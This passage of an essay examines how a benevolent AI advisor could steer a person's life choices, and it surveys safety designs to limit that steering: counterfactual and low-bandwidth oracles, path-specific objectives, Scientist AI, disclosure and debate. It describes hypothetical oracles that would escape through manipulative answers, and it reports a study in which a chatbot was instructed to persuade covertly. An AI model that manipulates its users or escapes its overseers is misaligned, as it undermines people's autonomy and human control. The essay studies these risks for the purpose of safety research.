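The more generous AI gives her 4,000 times as much as in the original example, but it leaves more of her future up to her. He considers the objection that this judges an AI by how it reached its decision, since a gift of $250 would be harmless if the AI had no target in mind. He accepts this. If he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care who found the cure, but people do care whether they steer their own lives. Hiding how reliable the AI is would not help, because people want to actually steer their lives, not just believe that they do. One reader suggested putting the point more simply by asking what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less hard.

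We can apply the blue shoes test to Ana too. If the advisor would nearly always have found facts that sent her abroad, even if she had been leaning more strongly towards the farm, then where she lives no longer depends much on her. How well she does in the job may still depend on her, as long as the advisor doesn't keep adjusting its help to reach a target. An advisor that gave her a great deal of information, without adjusting it to produce a particular life, could help her more than this one does and still leave more of the decision to her.

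Yudkowsky tentatively proposes that a superintelligence improve the rules of the world and then leave people to use them. Like gravity, the rules would apply without exceptions, and people would learn how they work and build accordingly, as they do with aeroplanes. One reader doubted that such rules could be simple enough for people to understand, since what people want from them is complicated. Another thought the AI would still determine what happened to everyone, unless the world were so simple that people could manage it better than the AI could.

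### Getting what one wants

It may seem perverse to treat good advice as a threat to freedom. Suppose Ana wrongly believes that her parents will be poor if they sell the farm, and would give up the job to prevent that. By correcting her, the advisor lets her act on what she cares about. If freedom means being able to get what you want, accurate advice gives people more of it, and an advisor that never gave any would leave them to act on their mistakes.

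Pettit finds a version of this view in Thomas Hobbes, for whom a person is unfree only when something external prevents them from doing what they prefer. He also cites Amartya Sen's claim that some economists fail to distinguish freedom from the satisfaction of preferences. Pettit answers both views with Isaiah Berlin's objection that if freedom only required getting what you prefer, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. By the same reasoning, an advisor could free Ana by making her content with whatever life it had chosen for her.

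We could avoid this by counting only the preferences she had before she asked for advice. She already wanted her parents to be comfortable, so the advisor clearly helped her by correcting her mistake about their income. But she had never ranked the farm against her profession, so we can't use her earlier preferences to judge whether the advisor freed her or decided for her on that question.

Pettit's theory can also accommodate what is right in this view. It holds that people must be capable of taking their options to be free, and knowledge can make them capable. If Ana hadn't known how to apply for the job, advice would have let her use an option she otherwise couldn't. But an advisor can gain more power over her choice even as it gives her more options.

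### The verdicts on Ana's choice

These verdicts apply to the Ana who goes abroad for the three true reasons that her advisor selected.

| Account | Did she choose freely? | Fact on which the verdict turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compatibilism | Yes | She weighed reasons she accepts, in character and without compulsion |
| MacKay | Yes | She could not treat a prediction of her choice as binding on her |
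| Frankfurt | Probably, though his example has a planner who never acts | She acted for her own reasons |
| Pereboom | No, if determinism is true, and no more so without the advisor | Causes beyond her control settled what she did |
| McKenna | Nobody has shown that she didn't | The advisor left her reasoning intact |
| Kane | Only in part | She had her own purposes, but the advisor settled their order |
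| Pettit | No, unless someone else can check the advisor | The advisor could have misled her without anyone stopping it |
| London and Heidari | Yes, if she already had an idea of a good life | The advisor served that idea and not its own ends |
| Yudkowsky | No, if it would have sent her abroad anyway | Where she lives would not have changed if she had leaned the other way |
| Freedom as getting what one wants | Yes, where she already had a preference | The advice corrected her mistakes about how to satisfy it |

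## Advice made weaker on purpose

Many of the objections to Ana's choice were about how the advisor picked its message. AI researchers have proposed advisors that cannot pick messages for their effect on the listener, or that gain nothing by doing so. All these designs give up some useful advice, and their inventors mostly had less friendly systems than Ana's in mind.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two of the designs without assuming that the oracle is benevolent. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, its main goal is to escape, and it can always find an answer that would get people to release it.

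### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

Suppose Ana asks a counterfactual oracle how likely the farm is to make a profit in five years. A random draw decides what happens to the answer. Usually, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and only then show Ana the answer. Occasionally, say one time in a hundred, nobody ever sees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automatic system then waits five years, checks the accounts and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The rule is

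R = I × S(F, o)

where *o* is the answer, F is what actually happens and S is a score for accuracy. I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise.

S has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the best average score by reporting what it expects. One such rule is minus the square of the error. Suppose the farm has a 60% chance of a profit, and a profit counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Answering 0.6 then scores −0.24 on average, while answering 0.9 scores −0.33. The oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads, so it has no reason to choose an answer for its effect on a reader.

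A counterfactual oracle also deals with self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose that if Ana reads "90%", she will borrow money for a new barn, and the chance of a profit will really be 90%. If she reads "20%", she will stop investing, and the chance will really be 20%. An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts that people read could give either answer and be right, and its choice would determine what happened to the farm. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the example of a trusted oracle whose share price predictions come true because people buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall. We could ask it to pick whichever prediction is better for humanity, but then it would need good values, and people turned to oracles partly to avoid having to give an AI good values. A counterfactual oracle has only one correct answer to Ana's question, the chance of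 a profit if nobody reads the forecast.

However, that answer may be wrong once she has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, a prediction of 6 is correct if nobody reads it, but if people do, the company makes 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true if people had read it. The network's error fell to zero on the predictions nobody read, but not on the ones people read.

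The oracle is also limited to questions that someone can score after the answer is erased. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is erased. Ana can ask about profits, but she can ask "would I be happier abroad?" only if somebody goes abroad after an erasure and there is an agreed way to measure happiness.

If an erasure happens, she must not put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle might foresee this, and its unread answer would then forecast what happens after she reads the second oracle's answer. In *Oracle paper*, an online discussion of the design, a reader suggested making the oracle assume that all its future answers will go unread too. The paper's author replied that the oracle would then be describing a world in which someone keeps asking and every answer is erased, which would probably make that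 person behave very strangely. With a 1% chance of erasure each time, three erasures in a row would happen once in a million times.

Rubi and Johannes found a similar problem when two companies each have such an oracle. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own prediction but people will read the other's. In the example above, if one predicts 6, the other's best prediction is 7.8. The first oracle's best prediction is then 8.88, the other's is 9.53, and so on towards 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction that the design was supposed to avoid.

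An advisor with this reward isn't benevolent in the sense assumed so far, because it aims to score well on accuracy and doesn't care how Ana's life goes. It would not skew a forecast to steer her toward the happier life, or warn her about things she hadn't asked about. She would still have good reason to defer to its forecasts. Whoever writes the questions would gain some of the power the advisor has lost. A cousin who wanted the farm could help Ana write questions about debts and barns and leave out the ones about what she would miss.

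### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose its answer from a list people fixed in advance. A choice among 16 options carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the same as four yes-or-no answers. A thousand-character message ordinarily takes about 8,000 bits to store, so a list rules out nearly everything a clever speaker could do with words.

The number of possible answer sequences grows quickly with repeated questions. Three answers from a list of 16 can form 4,096 sequences, more than the 720 messages Ana's advisor could make from its ten facts. Ten answers carry 40 bits and can form about 1.1 trillion sequences. Someone who completely trusted a yes-or-no oracle could get a whole computer program from it by asking whether each bit in turn was a 1, although nobody has to ask such questions.

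Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a case where people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. These people might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Even if each half is harmless by itself, the whole could be a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to check and reward each answer before asking for the next, and they want the oracle to care only about its reward for the current answer.

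Limiting the advisor to a list of 16 messages protects Ana less than it seems to. If each message independently has a 10% chance of sending her abroad, the chance that at least one of them would is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. With only two messages, it falls to 19%. But these figures hold only if her responses have little to do with trust. If the two messages are "keep the farm" and "go abroad", and she defers to the advisor because it is nearly always right, then the advisor can determine where she lives with a single bit of information.

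People read this oracle's answers, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards, so self-fulfilling predictions are a problem again. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. They recommend "top answer preserving" questions, where the answer that would have been best if the oracle had stayed silent is still best after it speaks. "Which of these 16 seeds will do best in the north field?" qualifies because the answer doesn't affect how the seeds grow. "Which life will Ana choose?" probably doesn't, because hearing the answer could change her choice.

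Some answers are hard to judge even afterwards. If an oracle recommends one research project from a list, people could fund it along with another picked at random, and reward the oracle for how much better the recommended project did. Ana could test a recommended seed the same way by sowing it next to a random one, but she couldn't test advice about how to live, because she can't live two lives and compare them.

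If the advisor is kind, a short list stops it from using order, emphasis and long persuasive conversations. This could matter a good deal, since present AI lost its lead over expert debaters when researchers limited it to human speed and length. But the advisor can still select the outcome, and because it can no longer give Ana any reasons, she has to follow its verdict without them or ignore it. If a free choice is one she makes for her own reasons, a list might leave her less free than a long talk with the same advisor would.

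### Ignoring one effect of a message

Under Armstrong's idea, the butler knows what the porridge will do to Petrov but ignores this when deciding what to serve. An advisor designed this way could speak at length. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to train such a system. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberate action could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

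An action can affect a system's reward by several routes, and the method counts only the routes that don't go through the delicate part. To score a message *m*, the designers calculate

score(*m*) = U(*m*, Z₀)

where U is how well things turn out and Z₀ is the state the delicate part would have reached after some default message. The system therefore gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing the delicate part.

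The paper's example is an agent fetching a melting ice cream. The long way round is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The new method scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will take the short way, because it still responds to changes in the delicate part, here the person's position, even though it has no incentive to cause them.

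In Ana's case, suppose her choice is the delicate part. The advisor thinks life abroad would be worth 8 to her and life on the farm 6. After a default message, she would be equally likely to choose either.

| Message | What she does | Ordinary score | Score with her choice held at even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ends with her grandfather's well | Stays | 6 | 7 |
| Ends with the job | Goes | 8 | 7 |
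| Mentions a tax refund she can claim either way | Equally likely to stay or go | 7.5 | 7.5 |

An ordinary benevolent advisor tells her about the job last. The indifferent advisor doesn't care whether she hears about the job or the well last, but it does have a reason to mention the refund.

This indifference becomes a problem if the employer cancels the post. Going abroad would then be worth 2, so if Ana hears nothing, her prospects average 4. If she hears about the cancellation, she stays and gets 6. But the indifferent advisor still scores telling her at 4, because it has to calculate as though the message would not affect her choice. It therefore has no reason to tell her the fact she needs most. The same is true of any fact that is useful only because it would change her mind, and much of the advice people ask for is useful in this way.

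We could instead treat what Ana cares about as the delicate part, and give the advisor credit for correcting her beliefs. The advisor would then tell her about the cancellation. But this has the same weakness as Harms's distinction between values and plans, because a fact about the well can change both. The advisor could also still choose which true facts to tell her based on the decision they will lead to, as long as they influence it through her beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues themselves say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

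Removing an advisor's incentive to influence people may not remove its influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where a program recommends articles and readers grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Ordinary training encouraged more predictable tastes. The new method reduced this drift without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, but some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. Removing the incentive therefore makes people safe only if their preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. Ana's preferences are not stable, since the order in which she hears a few facts can determine where she lives. An indifferent advisor would order the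 facts by something like clarity or a coin toss. She might still dislike having her life depend on that, but at least the advisor would not have chosen where she lives.

### Can a teacher be indifferent?

Byrnes sees much merit in indifference, but rejects it for a different reason in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He most wants advanced AI to discover important truths and explain them to people. A good explainer notices where a listener is confused and plans how to fix it, so it has to care what the listener ends up believing. He thinks an AI that didn't care would be incomprehensible and unhelpful. And since beliefs and desires are entangled, an AI that tries to shape people's beliefs comes close to trying to shape their desires.

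We can test whether the two aims are inseparable. Suppose the advisor explains the farm's accounts and the terms of the job, Ana then takes an exam, and the advisor is rewarded only for her mark, whatever she decides. One explanation would get her 95 out of 100 and lead her to stay, another would get her 95 and lead her to go, and a third would get her 80 and lead her to the life the advisor thinks is better for her. An advisor that cares only about her understanding rejects the third and has no preference between the first two. An advisor that cares about her decision might choose the third. The two advisors behave differently, so a teacher can care a great deal about what a pupil understands without caring what the pupil does next.

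The exam is harder to keep neutral. Someone has to decide whether it includes questions about her grandfather's well or her mother's health, and this could affect her choice as much as the order of the facts did. Ana could write the questions herself, but she would leave out whatever hadn't occurred to her. Teaching her thoroughly might also make her more likely to leave, even if her teacher had no preference, because people who learn more about the world often become more individualistic and less attached to tradition. Many people would welcome that change, but her parents might not.

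A reader of Byrnes's essay proposed a compromise. The AI would help people understand the questions they asked about and ignore what they might do with the answers. If it had concerns about the consequences, it could sometimes act on them, but only openly. For example, it should leave a note explaining its concern in terms a person could follow, and not frame the discussion to get a different result. Ana's advisor could then tell her plainly that it thought she was making a mistake. She would know what it wanted, and it wouldn't be using its skill to find the sentence most likely to change her mind. The reader accepted Byrnes's point that this would make some of the AI's help worse.

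### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed an advisor with no aims of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as "Scientist AI", a system that is not an agent but could help researchers or act as a check on other AIs. Bengio is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit he directs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he summed up the idea as making AI safe by building honesty into it.

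*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, which centres on a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. Its makers would build and use it in three steps.

First, they would rewrite most of the training text as reports of who claimed what. If the internet filled up with pages saying that the earth is flat, the predictor would learn that many people say so, and it would have to work out separately whether they were right. The rewriting is also meant to keep the predictor from picking up the aims of the people who wrote the text.

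They would then train the predictor to fit this fixed dataset. The training would not depend on what happened after people used its predictions, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. The predictor could still forecast how its answers would affect people, but training would never have rewarded it for causing one effect rather than another.

Finally, a separate program would use the predictor to check each answer before release. It would withhold any answer that raised the predicted probability of some specified harm too much, compared with giving no answer.

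Bengio and colleagues argue that such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To cause serious harm and get past this last check, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. As a rough illustration, if this took 100 particular errors, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all of them occurring would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Real errors are not independent, and the actual proof makes assumptions about how training works. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result does not cover honest mistakes or people who deliberately misuse the system.

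To handle self-fulfilling predictions, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Scientist AI* asking the predictor how likely an event would be *if* it gave a certain answer, and repeating this for different answers. They say getting accurate replies to such questions is still an open problem. If several answers would come true, the system could choose between them without considering the consequences, for example by picking the one that commits to the least about the future.

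For Ana's farm, either forecast, 20% or 90%, would prove accurate if she were told it. The 20% forecast is less definite because it is closer to even odds. If "commits to least" means this, the system would tell her 20%, she would stop investing, and the farm would probably fail. A benevolent advisor would say 90% and save it. The system could do better by giving her both forecasts and explaining that the outcome depends on whether she builds the barn, which would be useful advice and still leave the decision to her.

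A Scientist AI wouldn't steer Ana of its own accord, but it wouldn't look out for her either. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the evidence equally well, the system averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right, so it wouldn't be driven to find out what her father had told her. It may also refuse to answer. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that such a system may withhold knowledge, though he says it won't lie. The program that decides what to release does consider consequences, so if its makers counted breaking up a family business as a harm, it might hold back exactly the facts that would lead Ana to leave.

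### Whether an oracle becomes an agent when people follow its plans

Critics have objected to Scientist AI much as Tallinn objected to tools. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* points out that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an agent to do it. Others argue more generally that an oracle is useless unless people act on its answers, and that if they do, it is as much an agent as any other system.

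The best reply to the general claim is that agents are worrying because they choose their outputs to bring about a result, even when people try to prevent it. If people change how they will respond, an agent changes what it says to get the same result. An oracle answers according to a standard such as truth, so its answer stays the same and the result changes. For example, Asimov's Machine would ask a disobedient manager for 1,111 tonnes of steel to get 1,000. An oracle asked how much steel the region needed would say 1,000 whether or not the manager intended to obey.

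This shows that following an oracle's advice doesn't automatically turn the oracle into an agent. Whether it does depends on what people ask. The answer to "How much steel does the region need?" contains no plan. If Ana asks what she should say to make her parents agree to a sale, the true answer is a message selected for its effect on them. The oracle has no interest in the sale, but her parents hear the same carefully chosen words they would hear if it did. Someone who asks for the best program to run a robot and installs the result has supplied the goal and let the oracle work out how to achieve it. Both sides of the dispute accept that you can build an agent by connecting an oracle to the world in a loop, but they disagree about how dangerous it is to ask an oracle for plans.

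Bengio and colleagues also accept that people could use their predictor inside an agent. They want any goals to be in a separate program that people can inspect, with the predictor checking its actions for harm.

### Who would accept weaker advice

Weaker advice would put Ana at a disadvantage in competing with her neighbour for the field, though a smaller one than having no advice would. If her advisor stayed silent on 20 of her 100 decisions a year, she would get about 93 of the 100 right, while he would get 99 right.

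Developers face the same pressure. The critic who raised the cancer example argued that the best way to do science is to actively seek information, so a team that prevents its AI from doing this will always be behind teams that don't. Such an AI would have particular trouble learning about causes, because data alone often can't show whether one thing causes another or something else causes both. One reader replied that an AI could get quite far by assuming that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. The critic doubted that this would solve much.

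Counterfactual oracles are also inefficient to train, because they learn only from erased answers. With a 1% chance of erasure, people have to ask a hundred questions, on average, for each one the oracle can learn from. Rubi and Johannes add that an oracle that ignores all the effects of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knows how to train one reliably.

According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, the main practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that people want agents. Bengio now believes that Scientist AI, an honest predictor, can be made into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, and that it need not cost more than present systems. If he is right, developers would have less reason to reject the design. Critics say it may still arrive too late to matter. An agent built this way might be safe, but it would no longer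 be limited to giving advice.

Weakened advice seems more likely to last where outsiders can require it. Farquhar and colleagues mention that people may ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences, and that the law may treat deliberately moving a market price as manipulation. By the same reasoning, a regulator could require a forecaster read by millions of investors to ignore how its forecasts affect prices. Each investor might prefer a forecaster that favoured their own shares, but all would have reason to object to one that favoured somebody else's.

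Nobody would require this of an advisor that Ana uses at home, but she could choose different advisors for different questions. She competes with her neighbour on seed, repairs and sales, and she could take the strongest advice available on those. She decides only once whether to keep the farm, and she could use an indifferent advisor for that without falling behind her neighbour. Her life might be less happy than the one a benevolent advisor would have chosen for her. Governments cannot divide up their questions so easily, because in a crisis their most important decisions are also the ones where a better-advised rival has the greatest advantage.

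## Advice made open to inspection and challenge

Ana loses some of the help she came for when the advisor weakens its advice. She could instead let it say whatever it thinks best, as long as she can see what it is doing and argue with it.

### Telling the listener what the words will do

The simplest way for the advisor to open its advice to inspection is to add a note telling Ana how the order of its message will affect her choice and why it chose that order. She would also learn from the note that her wishes are so evenly balanced that the order of a few sentences can decide between them.

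Disclosure lets Ana test, while she can still change her mind, whether she is acting on her own reasons. If the job still seems the better reason after she has read the note, she is acting on her own reasons. If she distrusts both reactions, she can wait a few days and reread the facts in another order.

How much the advisor can still steer her depends on how she responds to the note. If the note leads her to ignore the order of the facts, all six arrangements of the same three facts have the same effect, reducing the advisor's 720 messages to 120 effective choices. But the advisor also chooses how to word the note. If there are five truthful wordings, it can pick among 600 combinations of facts and note.

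A further note explaining the first would bring new choices too, but this does little harm if each note changes her response less than the one before. Experiments so far have tested only the first step, so they don't show whether people respond this way.

### Labels, and warnings about intent

The most common disclosure in law and policy is only a label identifying a message as AI-written. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The researchers told some participants the author was an expert AI model, told others it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

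Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label that does this with a fuller disclosure. In the study, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The bot was not benevolent in the sense assumed here, because it was instructed to persuade people with facts and to hide that it was doing so. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw that label together with the bot's instructions.

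Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 points with the label, and 6.3 points when people had read the instructions. The label probably failed because people already knew that they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98–99% knew this afterward, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Those who read the instructions argued back more and wrote slightly more messages, so they had not just stopped paying attention.

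So about half of the effect remained even though people knew what the bot was for. Some of that remaining effect may be reasonable, since an accurate fact can still be a reason to change one's mind when it comes from a campaigner. The size of the drop is uncertain outside the experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which AI persuasion had already worked well, and they expect that such warnings may become less effective as people get used to them.

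With a benevolent advisor, disclosure could have the opposite effect and make Ana defer more. The campaign's instructions gave people reason to be suspicious, but Ana would read that the advisor wants her to be happy, and she already knows that it is nearly always right.

### Reasoning on display

Ana could also ask the advisor for its reasoning. One of Lange's reasons for not deferring to a system is that the user knows something it has plausibly not considered. Seeing the reasoning should make such gaps easier to spot.

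Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested almost exactly this. In their preregistered experiment, 752 people played hiring managers and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. They judged each candidate without help, then saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. In the second half of the experiment, they also received each candidate's rating for personality fit, the factor that counted most towards the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating, and designed the task so that people who had it could do better than the AI.

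People overruled the AI more often once they knew more than it did, but those who could see its reasoning overruled it less than those who couldn't. People agreed with it in 81.7% of final decisions if they saw a long version of the reasoning, 81.3% if they saw a brief one, and 77.3% if they saw only the words "AI is thinking". The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning and by 15.0 points for those who saw the long version. In the first half, when people knew nothing that the AI didn't, seeing the reasoning also made them agree with it slightly more, and there it helped them. The reasoning seems to have made people defer more in general, without helping them tell when to defer.

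These differences are small, and nobody had designed the reasoning to persuade. Still, the effect appeared after people had committed to their own answers, which is discouraging. If Ana decides before she asks, that may protect her judgment less than she hopes. But unlike the hiring managers, she can tell the advisor what her father said and ask it to think again.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) offer a conceptual explanation for this kind of deference in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, with no experiment of their own. A chain of thought, the text a language model writes on the way to its answer, reads like a person thinking, so the model seems like something one could defer to. People who believe that machines are superior then have a motive to defer. Yet the text may not match how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues cite a clinical study in which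 an explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". They also cite experiments on skin diagnosis in which experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better than laypeople did, but even experts are laypeople compared with a superintelligence.

They conclude that developers should actively discourage people from asking models to justify their outputs, and that trust should rest on trials of how well a system works, as it does for drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. I think this goes too far when the reader can check the reasons against something else. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes people using an AI assistant to review court cases for defects. They sometimes relied on it too much but still caught most of its mistakes, and the paper suggests that precise citations might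 especially help diligent staff. But citations only help people who check them. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also raise their trust when the sources barely support the claim.

Ana can open the farm's accounts to see what a new barn would cost, but she has no similar records to check when the advisor explains why she would be happier abroad.

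### Her own values, and either conclusion

An advisor might at least promise to reason only from what Ana herself cares about. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, ran an experiment that shows both the appeal of this promise and how little it rules out. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma:

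- One recommended the option that the person's values favoured, and argued from those values.
- One recommended the same option but argued from the value that mattered less to the person.
- One argued from the person's own values to the opposite option.

For example, someone who puts family first might expect to turn down a promotion. The last advisor would recommend taking it, because the extra money is a way of caring for the children. When people chose which advisor they would want to ask, 40% of their choices went to this one, 31% to the advisor that matched them in everything, and 29% to the one that matched only their decision.

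This suggests that many people want more from advice than agreement. But the experiment measured which advisor people preferred, not whether any of them helped people think better. The preference also weakened when people chose an advisor for new tasks. They turned down all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult the advisor, and in 38% when it would act for them.

The way Park and colleagues made the replies matters most for Ana. For each dilemma, a language model argued for each of the two options from each of the two values, and human readers could generally tell which option a reply recommended and which value it appealed to. An advisor that argues only from Ana's values can therefore still choose which option to recommend. Her wish to do right by her parents, for example, is a reason to keep the farm and also a reason to sell it so that they can live comfortably.

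### Debate

An opponent could point out to Ana that the same value supports the other conclusion. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using such an opponent to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Training rewards each debater only for winning, so the proposal does not assume that either is benevolent.

Suppose Ana asks whether the farm will make a profit in five years. One AI answers yes and another, equally capable, answers no. They take turns making short statements, and each can attack what the other has said. Ana then decides who won.

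Ana doesn't need to follow the whole argument. If the first debater's forecast rests on a calculation with 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong, the opponent says which half contains the mistake, and the first debater has to defend that half. The opponent then says which half of that half is wrong, and so on. After ten rounds, only one step is in dispute, perhaps the price of diesel on one page of the accounts, and Ana can look it up.

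This works only if lies are harder to defend than to expose. Defending a false answer requires a false step, which an honest opponent can keep challenging, while a true answer can be defended without one. If so, telling the truth is the best way to win, and Ana can learn from two debaters without trusting either. The assumption can fail if one debater builds an argument so tangled that the other knows it is wrong but cannot say where. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

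### Human judges and weaker machines

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged claims about COVID-19 were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% after it. Among people with mainstream beliefs, consultancy reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

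Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known subjects such as supersonic aircraft. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of the same model, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy stayed at roughly 50%. This is a modest success, because guessing would have given 50% and the debate group happened to start well below that. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave the best result, 65.3%.

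Consultancy differs from Ana's original arrangement, though the two look alike. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, researchers in the earlier experiments made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, and Carro and colleagues also had it argue for each answer in turn. Ana's truthful advisor would never do either. The experiments therefore show that debate can help someone who can't tell whether an advisor is honest, which may well be Ana's position. They don't show that she would judge better with two debaters than with one honest advisor.

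Results are less consistent when the judge is a weaker AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. One copy of the strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. Compared with consultancy, debate helped the judge in three pairings and made no difference in two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold for questions without a definite answer.

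Carro and colleagues also used AI judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. They then had panels of seven copies of one model discuss their verdicts. Copies in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. Carro and colleagues think this could challenge the assumption about lies. This seems to me only indirect evidence, since the judges were yielding to a majority, and in panels of different models they abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones.

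A superintelligent critic would easily be better than Ana at recognising wrong answers. It is much less clear that she could check what it said. She can look up the price of diesel, but if the last disputed step is a claim about how currency markets will respond to a drought, she can only decide whom to believe. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four oversight games, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

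### Debating what matters

If the debaters argue about whether Ana *should* keep the farm, they can still correct each other's facts, and each has a reason to mention what the other leaves out, so she would hear about both the barn and the well. But no one can expose "the farm matters more than your training" as a lie. Narrowing the dispute would only leave her with the farm and her training, which she hasn't ranked.

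The debater who finds the more effective words may then win. If each debater has two honest speeches to choose from, for example, Ana's decision could depend on which two she hears.

| Speech for going | She also hears about the well | She also hears about lonely emigrants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The job would use her training | Stays | Goes |
| The sale would make her parents comfortable | Goes | Stays |

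If the debaters take turns, whoever speaks second always wins. If the debater who wants her to go speaks first and brings up her training, the other brings up the well and she stays. If the first brings up her parents' comfort instead, the other brings up the lonely emigrants and she still stays. The debater who wants her to go can win the same way when it speaks second.

Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time, because earlier research suggested that speaking second could give an advantage. If Ana's debaters did the same, each would do best to choose a speech at random, and she would go abroad half the time. No one would have selected her future, so neither debater would have de facto control. But her choice would depend on which speeches happened to be paired, and she would be no happier to learn this than to learn that alphabetical order had decided it. She would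 do better to read all four speeches, notice that they pull her in different directions, and work out what she cares about more.

### Facts without a recommendation

An advisor could also give information without recommending a choice. Wiesenfeld and Nov asked laypeople about four advisor designs, in one scenario about health and one about money. Some designs put good outcomes first. One gave only information ("complete agency"), and one gave information and a recommendation ("guided agency"). People consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred an AI to give only information but a human expert to add a recommendation.

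The result for human experts fits earlier work. In six experiments, *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees’ judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) found that people thought human advisers less competent and less helpful when the advisers left the decision to them. But the preference for bare information from AI may not predict behaviour well. *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, a blog post about the study, quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov as saying that many people still use AI systems that make decisions for them.

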